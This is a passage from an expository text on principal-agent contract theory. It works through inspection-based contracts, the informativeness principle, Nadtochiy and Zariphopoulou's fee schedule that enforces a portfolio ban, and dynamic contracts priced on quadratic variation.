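$$0.63w-2\ \ge\ 0.56w-1,\qquad\text{so } w\ge 14.29.$$

The other two inequalities are unchanged and hold easily. The principal now pays 0.63 × 14.29 = 9.0 on average for honest work, more than the 7 that its output is worth. Again, no contract is cheaper, because honest work is only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely as the shortcut to go unflagged.

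If the inspection flags a share *d* of shortcuts, with *d* above 0.1, the least expected pay for honest work is

$$\max\Big(2.8,\ \frac{0.9}{d-0.1}\Big).$$

It is 90 when *d* is 11%, and it grows without limit as *d* falls towards 10%, the rate for honest work. The desired conduct passes the test at *d* = 11%, but no principal would pay 90 to get 7, so the principal still needs to calculate the cost of conduct that passes.

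Nearly all of the expense comes from limited liability. An agent who receives 9 for work that costs 2 gains 7. If the agent could pay the principal 7 at the start, the same incentives would cost the principal only 2, but an agent without savings can't make that payment.

### When honest work is worth paying for

To choose between the actions, the principal needs to know the cheapest contract that induces each one. A bonus of 2 for any success is enough to induce the shortcut, because the agent then expects 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4 from the shortcut and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from idling, and so is indifferent between them. The expected cost to the principal is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Let *D* be the harm the principal suffers from the shortcut.

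| Conduct induced | Value of output | Least expected pay | Principal's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Honest work, 60% of shortcuts flagged | 7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Honest work, 20% of shortcuts flagged | 7 | 9.0 | −2.0 |
| Shortcut | 7 | 1.4 | 5.6 − *D* |

With the better inspection, the principal prefers honest work to the shortcut when 4.2 > 5.6 − *D*, that is, when *D* > 1.4. With the weaker inspection, honest work is never worth inducing, however harmful the shortcut is. In that case the principal should accept the shortcut if *D* is below 3.6, and otherwise pay nothing and let the agent idle. Honest work is better than idling only if the inspection catches at least 28% of shortcuts.

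The threshold of 1.4 holds only if the contract never rewards a flag. Without that restriction, a principal who didn't mind the shortcut could induce it for less by paying 2.5 only for a *flagged* success. The shortcut produces flagged successes 42% of the time and idling only 2% of the time, so the expected pay falls to 1.05 and the threshold rises to 1.75. But a board probably wouldn't sign a contract that pays only for flagged successes.

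With several agents, inspections may also be scarce. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) treats a contract as a pay rule plus an amount of inspection. In its model, a set of actions, one for each agent, is fully implementable only if the inspections they require fit within a shared budget. Honest work may therefore be enforceable for either of two agents alone but not for both at once.

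Seeing the shortcut doesn't help a principal who can't prove it in court, unless something verifiable also distinguishes it from honest work. Hermalin and Katz were mainly interested in such principals. In one version of their model, the principal sees what the agent did and then, before the result is known, offers a fixed wage in place of the original contract. A risk-averse agent will accept a wage exactly as good as the original contract, and how good that contract is depends on what the agent did. The agent still has an incentive to work but bears no risk, and the principal gets any enforceable action at its first-best cost. But if the original contract pays for success alone, it is worth the same after honest work as after the shortcut, so the principal would offer the same wage in both cases.

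In *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, Edlin and Hermalin (2001) found a mistake in the 1991 paper's treatment of cases where both sides have bargaining power, and fixed it by making a slightly stronger assumption. The mistake didn't affect the test for enforceability, which they continued to use.

### More observations, and contracts that reward waste

The test is easier to pass when the principal observes more. Suppose the agent with three levels of effort does two separate jobs at the same level, with the same total costs of 0, 3 and 4, and the principal sees both results. Medium effort now produces exactly one success with probability 0.5. Low and high effort each do so with probability 0.32, so a coin toss between them does too, and it no longer matches medium effort. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) makes the same point about settings with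 many independent results, where a mixture of actions almost never produces the same pattern of results as a single action, so nearly every action is enforceable.

But this requires a contract that pays, for example, 16.67 for exactly one success and nothing for two. Medium effort then leaves the agent with 0.5 × 16.67 − 3 = 5.33, the same as low effort, and high effort leaves 1.33. An agent who can hide a success will instead choose high effort, hide one success whenever both jobs succeed, and collect the payment 96% of the time.

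A principal can rule out such behaviour by insisting that pay never falls as output rises, but this makes the test harder to pass. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) shows that an action is enforceable under such a rule exactly when no mixture of other actions costs less and produces output that is at least as good, meaning that for every level of output, the mixture is at least as likely as the target action to reach it. Medium effort fails this test because choosing high effort 70% of the time and low effort 30% of the time costs only 2.8, and produces at least one success with probability 0.78 instead of 0.75, and two with probability 0.46 instead of 0.25.

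If the conduct a principal forbids is both easier for the agent and more productive, a contract based on output alone can prevent it only by sometimes paying less for better results. The fake optimal contract for the fund had much the same flaw, which tempted the manager to lose or steal surplus money. To avoid this problem, the principal needs evidence of something other than output.

### Which evidence belongs in the contract

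Holmström's 1979 result about extra evidence, now known as the informativeness principle, says which signals deserve a place in the contract. Let *x* be the output, *y* the signal and *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) their joint probability density when the agent takes action *a*. The signal has no value exactly when the density splits into

$$f(x,y;a)=g(x,y)\,h(x;a).$$

In that case, anyone who knows the output learns nothing more about the action from the signal. Holmström proves that whenever the density doesn't split this way, some contract using both *x* and *y* makes both the principal and the agent better off than the best contract using *x* alone.

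Holmström illustrates this by supposing that the repairman's machine can also break down because of a part that the repairman doesn't look after. If the owner can tell which part failed, pay should depend on it. When the repairman's own part fails at time *x*, the evidence about effort is proportional to *x* − *a*, where *a* is the average life that the expected effort gives that part, so a failure before time *a* counts against the repairman. When the other part fails, the evidence is proportional to *x* alone, which never counts against the repairman because the repairman's own part was still working. For the same running time, the repairman should therefore earn more when the other part failed.

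A free signal is always worth using to some extent, even if it is very noisy. Using it adds risk to the agent's pay, but if pay depends on the signal only slightly, the harm from this risk is tiny even compared with the small gain in incentives. The principle doesn't measure how much a signal is worth, so a principal can't use it to decide whether to pay for one.

The principle also assumes a risk-averse agent and an unrestricted choice of contract. With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, an informative signal can be worthless. Setting the shortcut aside, suppose that after a failure the principal can read a work log, which looks good after 80% of honest failures and 10% of idle ones. A failure with a good log has probability 0.24 under honest work and 0.08 under idling, a ratio of 3. This is evidence of honest work, but success is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3.5. As Dütting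 and colleagues note in their 2026 survey, when the agent has only two actions, the principal pays least by rewarding only the observation with the highest ratio. The principal therefore leaves the log out of the contract, although a risk-averse agent would want it included.

In Holmström's model, output depends on effort, so a contract based on output already works to some extent and the signal improves it. Here, honest work and the shortcut give the same distribution of output, so a contract based only on output cannot enforce honest work. The signal can make it enforceable only by separating honest work from the shortcut, however much it reveals about effort in general. An attendance record that always shows whether the agent was idle would be very useful to the repairman's employer, but it would look the same for honest work and the shortcut. The inspection flags idling no more often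 than honest work, yet only the inspection can deter the shortcut. A principal with both the attendance record and the better inspection could pay 2.22 if the agent attends and is not flagged, and get honest work for an expected payment of 2, which equals the agent's cost.

So no single ranking of signals suits every principal. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) credits a 1982 article by Frøystein Gjesdal with first showing that one signal can be better than another for incentives without being more informative in Blackwell's sense. A signal is more informative in that sense if adding noise to it can reproduce the other signal. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* examines when one source of information is cheaper for the principal whatever the agent's costs and whatever the target. Neither the attendance record nor the inspection meets that standard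 against the other.

The best time to look for evidence also changes. In the example with the shortcut, the principal needs to inspect only successes, because the agent earns nothing for a failure whether or not it is flagged. Holmström, by contrast, suggests that a principal could save money by investigating only when output is poor.

The fund in the first section has two independent risky assets, one permitted and one forbidden, with the same expected return and volatility. Keeping half the fund in the permitted asset and half in cash gives the same distribution of final wealth as keeping half in the forbidden asset and half in cash. This is another reason why reshaping the fee schedule couldn't keep the manager out of the forbidden asset. Watching the fund's wealth every day and measuring its quadratic variation wouldn't help either, because the two portfolios are equally volatile. The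 assets' prices, which Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou's contract also uses, do help, because the fund's wealth moves with the price of whichever asset the manager holds.

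## Building a pay rule that makes the target strategy optimal

Asset prices are some evidence of what the manager held, and the board must now use that evidence to set the manager's fee. The contract that Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou construct depends only on the fund's final wealth and the final prices of the two assets, relative to their starting values, and does not mention the ban.

The board wants the manager to keep 75% of the fund in the permitted asset and 25% in cash, and must find a pay rule that makes this strategy the manager's only best choice from every date and every level of wealth. This reverses the ordinary portfolio problem, in which the manager knows the pay rule and works out the best strategy. The board's reasons for disliking the forbidden asset no longer matter at this stage, because they affect the contract only through the target strategy.

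### The crude contract and added money

If nobody ever adds money, the fake optimal contract is enough. It pays *u*₀ only if final wealth equals $X_T^*$, the wealth the target strategy would have produced. The board can calculate $X_T^*$ from market prices.

This works even though the principal can't tell from one year's results what the manager held. A different portfolio could end the year at the same figure by chance, but the manager has to trade before knowing what that figure will be. If two strategies are certain to end with the same wealth, the difference between them is a portfolio that starts and ends at zero whatever the market does. When neither asset duplicates the other, the only such portfolio is an empty one, so only the target strategy is certain to earn the fee.

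This contract fails after a deposit, because the manager then gets paid only if the surplus disappears. The board could instead pay *u*₀ whenever final wealth is *at least* the required figure. The manager would then have no reason to destroy the surplus. But if the investor adds $20 million to a $100 million fund on the first day, the manager could run $100 million according to the target, put the other $20 million into the forbidden asset, and still be sure of the fee.

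Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou trace the problem to the rule that pay cannot depend directly on deposits. Without this rule, the board could recalculate the required figure after each deposit, though they think such a contract would be much harder to implement. Funds do keep records of deposits, so a real board might still prefer that contract.

### Working backwards from the strategy

To find a pay rule that survives deposits, Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou follow what the contract is worth to the manager over time. Let *U*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) be that value, up to a constant multiple, when the fund holds *x* at time *t* and the manager follows the target from then on. As the market moves and the manager trades, the value goes up and down. The target is the manager's only best strategy if this value

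- stays the same on average while the manager follows the target, and
- falls on average whenever the manager does anything else.

Mathematicians call a process that stays level on average a martingale, and one that never rises on average a supermartingale. A manager who departs from the target loses expected pay for as long as the departure lasts, and can't win it back later because no strategy makes the value rise on average. A deposit changes *x*, but the two conditions hold at every *x*, so the target is still best afterwards. The contract is then

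$$C(x)=u_0\,\frac{U_T(x)}{U_0(X_0)}.$$

The board still has to find a *U* that passes this test. Write its movements as

$$dU_t(x)=b_t(x)\,dt+a_t(x)\cdot dW_t,$$

where *W* stands for the random shocks that move the market, *a* for the response of *U* to those shocks, and *b* for its drift. Let π be the amounts held in the assets, σπ the exposure to the shocks that these holdings create, and λ the market price of risk, which is the extra expected return for bearing each shock. With subscripts for derivatives with respect to wealth, the average rate of change of *U*<sub>t</sub>(*X*<sub>t</sub>) is

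$$b+U_x\,\lambda\cdot\sigma\pi+\tfrac12U_{xx}|\sigma\pi|^2+a_x\cdot\sigma\pi.$$

The second term is the benefit from expected returns. The third is the penalty for risk, which is negative because *U* is concave. The last term rewards the manager for having more wealth at times when an extra dollar in the fund adds more to the manager's pay. This term is zero in the fund's market if the fee depends only on final wealth, so steering the manager from one asset towards another takes a fee that also depends on something else, such as asset prices.

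As a function of the exposure, the whole expression is a parabola that opens downwards, with its peak at

$$\sigma\pi=-\frac{\lambda U_x+a_x}{U_{xx}}.$$

The test requires the peak to be exactly zero. When there are as many assets as shocks, as in the fund's market, this gives

$$dU_t=\frac{|\lambda U_x+a_x|^2}{2\,U_{xx}}\,dt+a_t\cdot dW_t.$$

This equation is nonlinear, and it can't be solved in the usual way, backwards in time from a known final value, because the final value is the contract that the board is looking for. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou know of no general proof that solutions exist.

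They get around this by using the strategy, which the board has already chosen. If the peak has to be at the target π\*, the formula for the peak determines *a*:

$$a_x=-\lambda U_x-\sigma\pi^*U_{xx}.$$

With this choice, the numerator in the equation becomes |σπ\*|² times the square of *U*<sub>xx</sub>, and one factor cancels:

$$dU_t=\tfrac12|\sigma\pi^*|^2\,U_{xx}\,dt+a_t\cdot dW_t.$$

The equation is now linear in *U* and runs forwards in time from a starting function that the board can choose. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou differentiate the equation twice, apply a known theorem on linear stochastic equations to −*U*<sub>xx</sub>, and integrate twice to recover *U*.

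Their main theorem is that the resulting contract is optimal if the target varies smoothly with wealth, −*U*<sub>xx</sub> stays positive, and the averages in the supermartingale test are well behaved. The 2018 draft by Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou included a proof that −*U*<sub>xx</sub> is always positive, but the revised version makes this an assumption. If a target isn't smooth but smooth strategies can come close to it, the contract can come as close to optimal as the board likes. The same *U* gives a contract for every possible final date, so the board could offer a menu of contracts and let the manager choose how long to serve.

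### The contract for the fund

When expected returns and volatilities are constant and the target is a fixed fraction of the fund, the equation has an explicit solution:

$$C(x)=u_0\left(\frac{x}{X_0}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}Q_T,\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

*Q*<sub>T</sub> depends only on the returns of the two assets, and the board is free to choose ε. For the fund with the 75% target, a one-year contract and ε = 1/2,

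$$Q_T=1.019\left(\frac{S^1_T}{S^1_0}\right)^{-0.558}\left(\frac{S^2_T}{S^2_0}\right)^{-0.907},$$

where *S*¹ is the price of the permitted asset and *S*² the price of the forbidden one. Pay rises with the square root of the fund's wealth and falls when either asset does well, especially the forbidden one. It is never negative, so this contract satisfies limited liability.

Suppose the fund starts with $100 million, the expected fee is $1 million, and the permitted asset rises by 6% over the year. The table compares a manager who follows the target with one who ignores the ban and holds the portfolio the investor would prefer, about 47% in the permitted asset and 45% in the forbidden one.

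| Forbidden asset's return | Final wealth, target | Final wealth, ban ignored | Pay, target | Pay, ban ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | $104.9m | $116.6m | $796,000 | $840,000 |
| −15% | $104.9m | $96.2m | $1,171,000 | $1,121,000 |

In the good year, ignoring the ban makes the fund nearly $12 million richer, but *Q*<sub>T</sub> is low, so the manager gets little of the benefit. In the bad year, *Q*<sub>T</sub> is high, so the loss affects the manager more. The manager earns more by ignoring the ban in about 56% of years, but the losses in the other 44% slightly outweigh the gains.

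### A shorter form and a one-line proof

*Q*<sub>T</sub> has a simple meaning, although Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou don't give it. Let *H*<sub>T</sub> be the state-price density, the random factor that gives any future payoff *Y* its market price today, *E*[*H*<sub>T</sub>*Y*]. In the fund's market, with θ = σ*p*\* for the exposure created by the target fractions *p*\*,

$$H_T=e^{-\frac12|\lambda|^2T-\lambda\cdot W_T},\qquad \frac{X^*_T}{X_0}=e^{(\lambda\cdot\theta-\frac12|\theta|^2)T+\theta\cdot W_T}.$$

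In the same notation, the published formula for *Q*<sub>T</sub> is

$$Q_T=e^{-\frac12|\lambda|^2T+\varepsilon(\lambda\cdot\theta-\frac12|\theta|^2)T-(\lambda-\varepsilon\theta)\cdot W_T}.$$

Collecting the terms that contain ε gives

$$Q_T=H_T\left(\frac{X^*_T}{X_0}\right)^{\varepsilon},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C=\frac{u_0}{X_0}\,H_T\,X_T^{1-\varepsilon}\,(X^*_T)^{\varepsilon}.$$

The manager's pay is therefore a geometric average of the fund's wealth and the wealth the target would have earned, multiplied by the state-price density, *H*<sub>T</sub>. The board can calculate *H*<sub>T</sub> from asset prices too. Its reciprocal is what one dollar grows to in the portfolio with the highest expected logarithmic growth. In this market, that portfolio has 93% of its wealth in the permitted asset and 91% in the forbidden one, with the excess over 100% funded by borrowing.

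The new form makes it easy to prove that the contract works. Hölder's inequality says that for nonnegative random quantities *A* and *B*, the average of $A^{1-\varepsilon}B^{\varepsilon}$ is at most $E[A]^{1-\varepsilon}E[B]^{\varepsilon}$, with equality only if *A* and *B* are proportional. Taking *A* = *H*<sub>T</sub>*X*<sub>T</sub> and $B=H_TX_T^*$,

$$E[C]\ \le\ \frac{u_0}{X_0}\,E[H_TX_T]^{1-\varepsilon}\,E[H_TX^*_T]^{\varepsilon}\ \le\ u_0.$$

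The last step holds because a fund that starts with *X*₀ and never goes into debt can't produce a payoff with a market price above *X*₀. The manager earns the full *u*₀ on average only if the fund's final wealth equals the target's in every state of the market, and only the target strategy guarantees that.

The proof also covers added money. Suppose that a deposit brings the fund to ξ at time τ. The same inequality, with averages taken from that moment, gives

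$$E_\tau[C]\ \le\ \frac{u_0}{X_0}\,H_\tau\,\xi^{1-\varepsilon}\,(X^*_\tau)^{\varepsilon},$$

with equality only if the manager applies the target fractions to the enlarged fund. The board doesn't have to know about the deposit, and goes on calculating the target's wealth from the original *X*₀.

With ε = 1/2, a deposit of $20 million on the first day raises the expected fee from $1 million to about $1,095,000. The manager therefore has a reason to look after the money. But stealing all of it would cost the manager only about $95,000 in expected pay, so the board still has to prevent theft by other means.

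The short form also shows why ε must be strictly between 0 and 1. At ε = 0, pay is a fixed multiple of *H*<sub>T</sub>*X*<sub>T</sub>, which has the same average under every ordinary strategy, so the manager has no reason to prefer one over another. (The article describes this limit as a ratio with *Q*<sub>T</sub> in the denominator, but by its own formula *Q*<sub>T</sub> should multiply the fund's return.) At ε = 1, the contract no longer depends on the fund's wealth.

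El Karoui and Mrad (2010), in *Stochastic Utilities With a Given Benchmark Portfolio*, had already given a more general formula, which also covers targets whose fractions change with the size of the fund. In the notation used here, and up to a constant, it is

$$U_T(x)=H_T\int_0^x u'\big(y_T(z)\big)\,dz,$$

where *u* is any suitable increasing concave function and *y*<sub>T</sub>(*z*) is the starting capital that the target strategy would have turned into *z* by time *T*. The formula requires that, under the target, a fund that starts with more money always stays ahead of one that starts with less. The proof uses only concavity:

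$$U_T(X_T)-U_T(X^*_T)\ \le\ (X_T-X^*_T)\,u'(X_0)\,H_T,$$

and the right side can't be positive on average, because the manager's payoff can't have a higher market price than the target's. Setting $u'(y)=y^{-\varepsilon}$ for a target with fixed fractions gives the fund's contract.

Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou cite closely related work by El Karoui and Mrad and describe their own construction as much shorter and more direct. For the fund, though, the older formula takes fewer steps. El Karoui and Mrad were describing how an investor's preferences might evolve, while Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou used such a function as a fee to enforce a ban.

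### How strong the incentive is

The proof shows that the manager does best by following the target, but not how much the manager would lose by doing something else. For a manager who holds fixed fractions *p* instead of *p*\*, the formulas above give

$$E[C]=u_0\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,|\sigma(p-p^*)|^2\,T\Big).$$

Here |σ(*p* − *p*\*)| is the tracking error, the volatility of the difference between the two portfolios' returns. It is about 9.8% a year for the portfolio that ignores the ban. The factor ε(1 − ε) is largest at ε = 1/2, where a manager who holds that portfolio for a year loses 0.12% of the expected fee, or $1,200 on an expected fee of $1 million.

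Small breaches cost even less because the loss grows with the square of the tracking error. A manager who moves $10 million of the fund's cash into the forbidden asset gives up about $78 a year. A perk worth more than that could make the breach worthwhile, even though the board started with an infinite penalty for any breach.

The investor could also pay the manager to ignore the ban. In this example, dropping the ban is worth about 0.96% of the fund, or roughly $960,000, a year to the investor. The contract ensures that a deposit won't tempt the manager, but a side payment of a few thousand dollars would leave both better off.

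Deterring a breach with a larger fee is expensive. On a fund of $100 million, the expected fee would have to be about $83 million for the manager to lose $100,000 a year by ignoring the ban. The board could instead pay *k* times the original contract and charge the manager a fixed (*k* − 1)*u*₀. This leaves the expected fee under the target unchanged and makes the loss from a breach *k* times as large. With *k* = 100, ignoring the ban costs the manager 12% of the expected fee, but the manager could end up owing as much as 99 times that fee. Hardly any manager would sign a contract that gives up limited liability in this way.

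A fund that takes no new money can do better. Consider the contract

$$C=\frac{u_0}{X_0}\,H_T\,\min(X_T,\,X^*_T),$$

which gives no credit for wealth above what the target would have earned. It still pays *u*₀ on average under the target and is never negative, and ignoring the ban now costs the manager about 3.9% of the expected fee in a year, more than thirty times as much as before. But if money comes in, the manager can put the surplus into the forbidden asset without losing any pay, just as under the modified crude contract. To punish small departures heavily, pay has to bend sharply at the level of wealth the board expects. A concave pay rule that keeps rising with wealth can't bend sharply at every level, so a contract that has to work after any deposit gives up some of its force.

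### How much depends on the assumptions

The manager in this model treats deposits as unrelated to performance, but in practice good returns attract money. A manager who expects the forbidden asset to bring in 0.24% more money at the start of the year, or $240,000 for the example fund, would recover everything the contract takes away for ignoring the ban.

The assumption that the manager is risk-neutral matters much more. Suppose instead that the manager maximises the average logarithm of pay, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion. The logarithm of *C* is (1 − ε) times the logarithm of the fund's wealth, plus terms the manager can't influence. The manager therefore maximises the fund's expected logarithmic growth, which means putting 91% of the fund into the forbidden asset, twice what the investor would have chosen without the ban. Even a manager with a relative risk aversion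 of 0.1 would put about 16% into it. The contract cuts pay when the asset does well, and a risk-averse manager protects against those cuts by buying the asset.

If the board knows the manager's utility function, it can set payments so that the manager's *utility* follows the formula, and the target is then optimal again. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou object that the board would have to subtract the manager's utility, instead of the money it pays, from its own objective, or else state the participation constraint in money instead of utility. They find neither natural. *Backward SDE characterization of the finite horizon Principal-Agent problem* (2026) notes that hidden actions do not reduce the principal's payoff when the agent is risk-neutral, because the second best then coincides with the first best. This is no longer true in the case the paper then studies, where both parties have exponential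 utility.

The model also includes no private cost of managing the fund, and the board subtracts pay from *J* as a separate term. If pay were inside *J*, the board could not choose the target first and the contract afterwards, and would have to optimise over solutions of the stochastic equation.

Some other models of delegated investment do include private costs. In *Conditional Analysis and a Principal-Agent Problem* (Backhoff and Horst, 2014), the manager trades at fixed dates and bears a cost for each choice of portfolio. The model allows a wide range of attitudes to risk. When an optimal contract exists, it consists of cash, a mixture of the fund's wealth and a benchmark portfolio, and generally a derivative on the asset prices.

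*Delegated portfolio management with random default* (Gennaro and Mastrolia, 2024) models a risk-averse manager who bears a cost for straying from a benchmark strategy. Neither party knows when the contract will end, since the market may collapse or, with life insurance, the customer may die. Pay can depend on the asset prices, the fund's value and risk, and whether the market has failed. However, the investor cares only about the wealth left after paying the manager, and the model restricts the manager to a set of permitted portfolios. A ban on certain portfolios would be built into that set, so pay would not have to enforce it.

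For a real board, the most serious problem may be that the contract relies on the assets' expected returns. Let μ be the true expected returns, which the manager knows, μ̂ the ones the board used to write the contract, and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances. Repeating the calculation of expected pay with the two sets of returns shows that the manager's best portfolio is

$$p=p^*+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\hat\mu).$$

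Suppose the board believes that the forbidden asset's expected return is 8% when it is really 9%. With ε = 1/2, the manager then does best by putting 43% of the fund into the forbidden asset and cutting the permitted one to 48%. The manager gains only about 0.11% of the expected fee, but nothing in the contract offsets even that small gain. The board can't expect to avoid such errors, because with a volatility of 25%, even 25 years of data give an estimate of the expected return with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A larger ε makes the holding less sensitive to errors, but even as ε approaches 1, the same mistake leads the manager to put 21% of the fund into the forbidden asset, and by then the incentive has almost disappeared.

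Several papers drop the assumption that everyone knows the parameters. *Robust Contracting in General Contract Spaces* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Beissner and Horst, 2019) includes the case of an investor dealing with a broker whose view of the market is private. The investor doesn't know how likely each possible view is, and guards against unfavourable possibilities. The paper proves that there is an optimal menu of contracts for the broker to choose from, but its setting is too general to yield a formula for the menu.

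In *Moral Hazard, Dynamic Incentives, and Ambiguous Perceptions* (2021), the principal and the agent each consider a range of possible growth rates and judge a contract by the worst rate in their own range. The agent's response to a contract depends only on the agent's range, but the principal must consider both ranges when designing it. In *Dynamic optimal contract under parameter uncertainty with risk averse agent and principal* (2018), the agent's quality is unknown and the parties learn about it over time.

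The contract must also be able to use all the market information the manager has. If the board couldn't observe the forbidden asset's price, it couldn't calculate *H*<sub>T</sub> or use the contract above. Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou explain that some targets, possibly including the one the board likes best, then have no contract that makes them optimal. They leave open the general problem of describing which targets still have one.

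## Paying on the path of results when actions are partly hidden

The board in Nadtochiy and Zariphopoulou's model sees the fund's wealth only on the final date. Many principals can watch results as they develop. A board can get the fund's value every day, and an electricity producer can read a smart meter every half hour. The path of results can reveal conduct that the final result does not, and the principal can base pay on that path.

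### What a path reveals

Suppose two assets move independently, each with a volatility of 1, and a manager holds *v*₁ of the first and *v*₂ of the second. The quadratic variation of the fund's value, the sum of its squared changes, grows at the rate *v*₁² + *v*₂². The holdings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) all give a rate of 25. The path of the fund's value therefore shows how much risk the manager is taking, but not how that risk is split between the two assets.

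The principal can tell the three portfolios apart by multiplying each change in the fund's value by the first asset's return over the same interval and adding up the products. This sum is their covariation, and it grows at the rate *v*₁, which is 3, 4 or 5. Once the principal knows *v*₁, the total of 25 gives the size of *v*₂ but not its sign. The principal therefore can't distinguish a holding of 4 in the second asset from a short position of 4, which is a bet that the asset's price will fall.

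These measurements become more accurate when the principal observes the portfolio's value more often. If the holdings don't change, the quadratic variation calculated from *n* evenly spaced observations has a relative error of about √(2/*n*), or 9% for a year of daily values and 1.4% for 10,000 observations. More frequent observation doesn't improve an estimate of the expected return, which needs more years of data, so risk-taking is a much better basis for pay than skill.

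The fund with the 75% target shows what a board could learn. The table gives the annual rates for the target and for the portfolio that ignores the ban.

| | Quadratic variation of the fund's return | Covariation with permitted asset | Covariation with forbidden asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.0225 | 0.0300 | 0.0188 |
| Ban ignored | 0.0321 | 0.0300 | 0.0400 |

The covariation with the permitted asset is the same in both rows, so a board that checked only this figure would miss the breach. With both covariations, the board can solve two equations for the two holdings. It could then pay the fee only if the forbidden holding is zero. Economists call this a forcing contract, because it pays the agent only for the prescribed conduct. It deters breaches far more strongly than the contract based on final wealth, as long as the board can tell deposits from returns.

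A real fund may hold hundreds of assets, some with no public price. The board then has fewer measurements than holdings to identify, so the manager's conduct stays partly hidden.

### Putting a price on risk

Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2015), in *Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management*, worked out what to pay in this situation. In their main example, an agent manages two independent assets with unit volatility and expected returns *b*₁ and *b*₂. Moving a holding *v*<sub>i</sub> away from its starting level α<sub>i</sub> costs the agent β<sub>i</sub>(*v*<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>)²/2. The green-bond model, which extends this one, uses the same form of cost. Both parties have exponential utility, with risk aversion *R*<sub>A</sub> for the agent and *R*<sub>P</sub> for the principal. The principal cares only about final wealth minus pay, but the same kind of contract also works for principals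 who care directly about conduct.

With constant rates and a starting value of zero, the contract can take the form

$$\xi=\xi_0+Z\,X_T+\tfrac12\big(\Gamma+R_AZ^2\big)\langle X\rangle_T+\Gamma_1\langle X,B^1\rangle_T .$$

Here ⟨*X*⟩ is the quadratic variation of the fund's value, and the last term is the covariation of the fund's value with the random part of the first asset's return. The principal can include that term only if the contract may refer to the first asset's price.

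An agent with exponential utility values a risky payment at its average minus *R*<sub>A</sub>/2 times its variance. The agent's share *Z* of the fund creates a variance of *Z*²⟨*X*⟩, so the part of the contract with *R*<sub>A</sub>*Z*² exactly repays the agent for bearing it. The agent then simply chooses the holdings that maximise

$$Z(b_1v_1+b_2v_2)+\tfrac12\Gamma(v_1^2+v_2^2)+\Gamma_1v_1-\text{cost}.$$

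*Z* rewards expected return, Γ puts a price on total risk, and Γ₁ puts a price on the first asset alone. Without the last of these, the agent chooses

$$v_i=\frac{Zb_i+\beta_i\alpha_i}{\beta_i-\Gamma},$$

as long as Γ is smaller than both β₁ and β₂. If Γ is larger than either, the reward for risk grows faster than the agent's cost, and the agent takes as much risk as possible.

Cvitanić and colleagues consider only contracts of this general type, with rates that may vary over time, because the agent's response to them is predictable. They prove that this restriction excludes no contracts when the agent controls only the drift, as in Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model.

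### When the contract can use one asset's price

A principal who could dictate the holdings would choose

$$v_i^{FB}=\frac{b_i+\beta_i\alpha_i}{\beta_i+\bar R},\qquad \frac1{\bar R}=\frac1{R_A}+\frac1{R_P},$$

and give the agent a share *R*<sub>P</sub>/(*R*<sub>A</sub> + *R*<sub>P</sub>) of the fund's value, which divides the risk efficiently.

If the contract can use the first asset's price, the principal can measure *v*₁ and the size of *v*₂, so the agent can hide little. Cvitanić and colleagues set Γ = β₂ and *Z* = −α₂β₂/*b*₂, so every term containing *v*₂ cancels. The agent is then indifferent about the second asset, and a suitable Γ₁ makes the first-best amount of the first asset the agent's best choice. They assume that an indifferent agent does what suits the principal. An agent with even a slight private reason to prefer another holding would choose that one instead.

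They also state that this contract gives the principal the first-best payoff, but their formulas imply that it generally doesn't, because the value of *Z* that makes the agent indifferent is usually not the share that divides the risk efficiently. That value can be negative, in which case the agent's pay falls when the fund gains.

A forcing contract solves this problem. The principal pays the agent the efficient share if the quadratic variation and covariation match the first-best holdings, and imposes a heavy penalty otherwise. The agent could still reverse the sign of *v*₂ undetected. But when *b*₂ is positive and the agent didn't start with a short position, the reversal lowers the expected return without reducing the agent's cost, so the agent has no reason to do it.

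### When it cannot

Without the asset's price, the principal has only *Z* and Γ to control two holdings and divide the risk. Setting *Z* = 1 and Γ = −*R̄* produces the first-best holdings but makes the agent bear all the risk. Any other *Z* divides the risk better but moves the holdings away from the first best, unless the first-best holdings are proportional to the assets' expected returns. In that case, *Z* can take its efficient value, and Γ adjusts the size of the whole portfolio. This is always possible when the agent has no private costs, and a plain share of the output is then enough.

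The paper's numerical example uses *R*<sub>A</sub> = 10, *R*<sub>P</sub> = 0.58, α₁ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.4, β₂ = 1, *b*₁ = 0.4 and *b*₂ = 1, and varies α₂, the agent's starting exposure to the second asset. The paper graphs the results, and the figures below, calculated from its formulas, give three points. Each payoff is the guaranteed amount that the principal would find as good as the uncertain payoff, over one unit of time, when the agent's outside option is worth zero.

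| α₂ | First-best holdings | Holdings under the best contract | First-best payoff | Payoff, best contract | Payoff without quadratic variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1.45 | 0.63, 1.58 | 0.63, 1.58 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.63, 2.58 | 0.39, 2.62 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

When α₂ is 0, the agent starts with none of the asset that has the higher expected return. A larger *Z* would encourage the agent to buy more of it, but would also put more risk on the agent, who is 17 times as risk-averse as the principal. The principal therefore accepts a holding of 0.18 and loses about 45% of the first-best payoff.

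When α₂ is 3, the agent starts with too much of the second asset. The principal's charge for risk applies to all risk, so it brings the second holding down to about the right level but also cuts the first from 0.5 to 0.39. The principal wanted to raise the first to 0.63.

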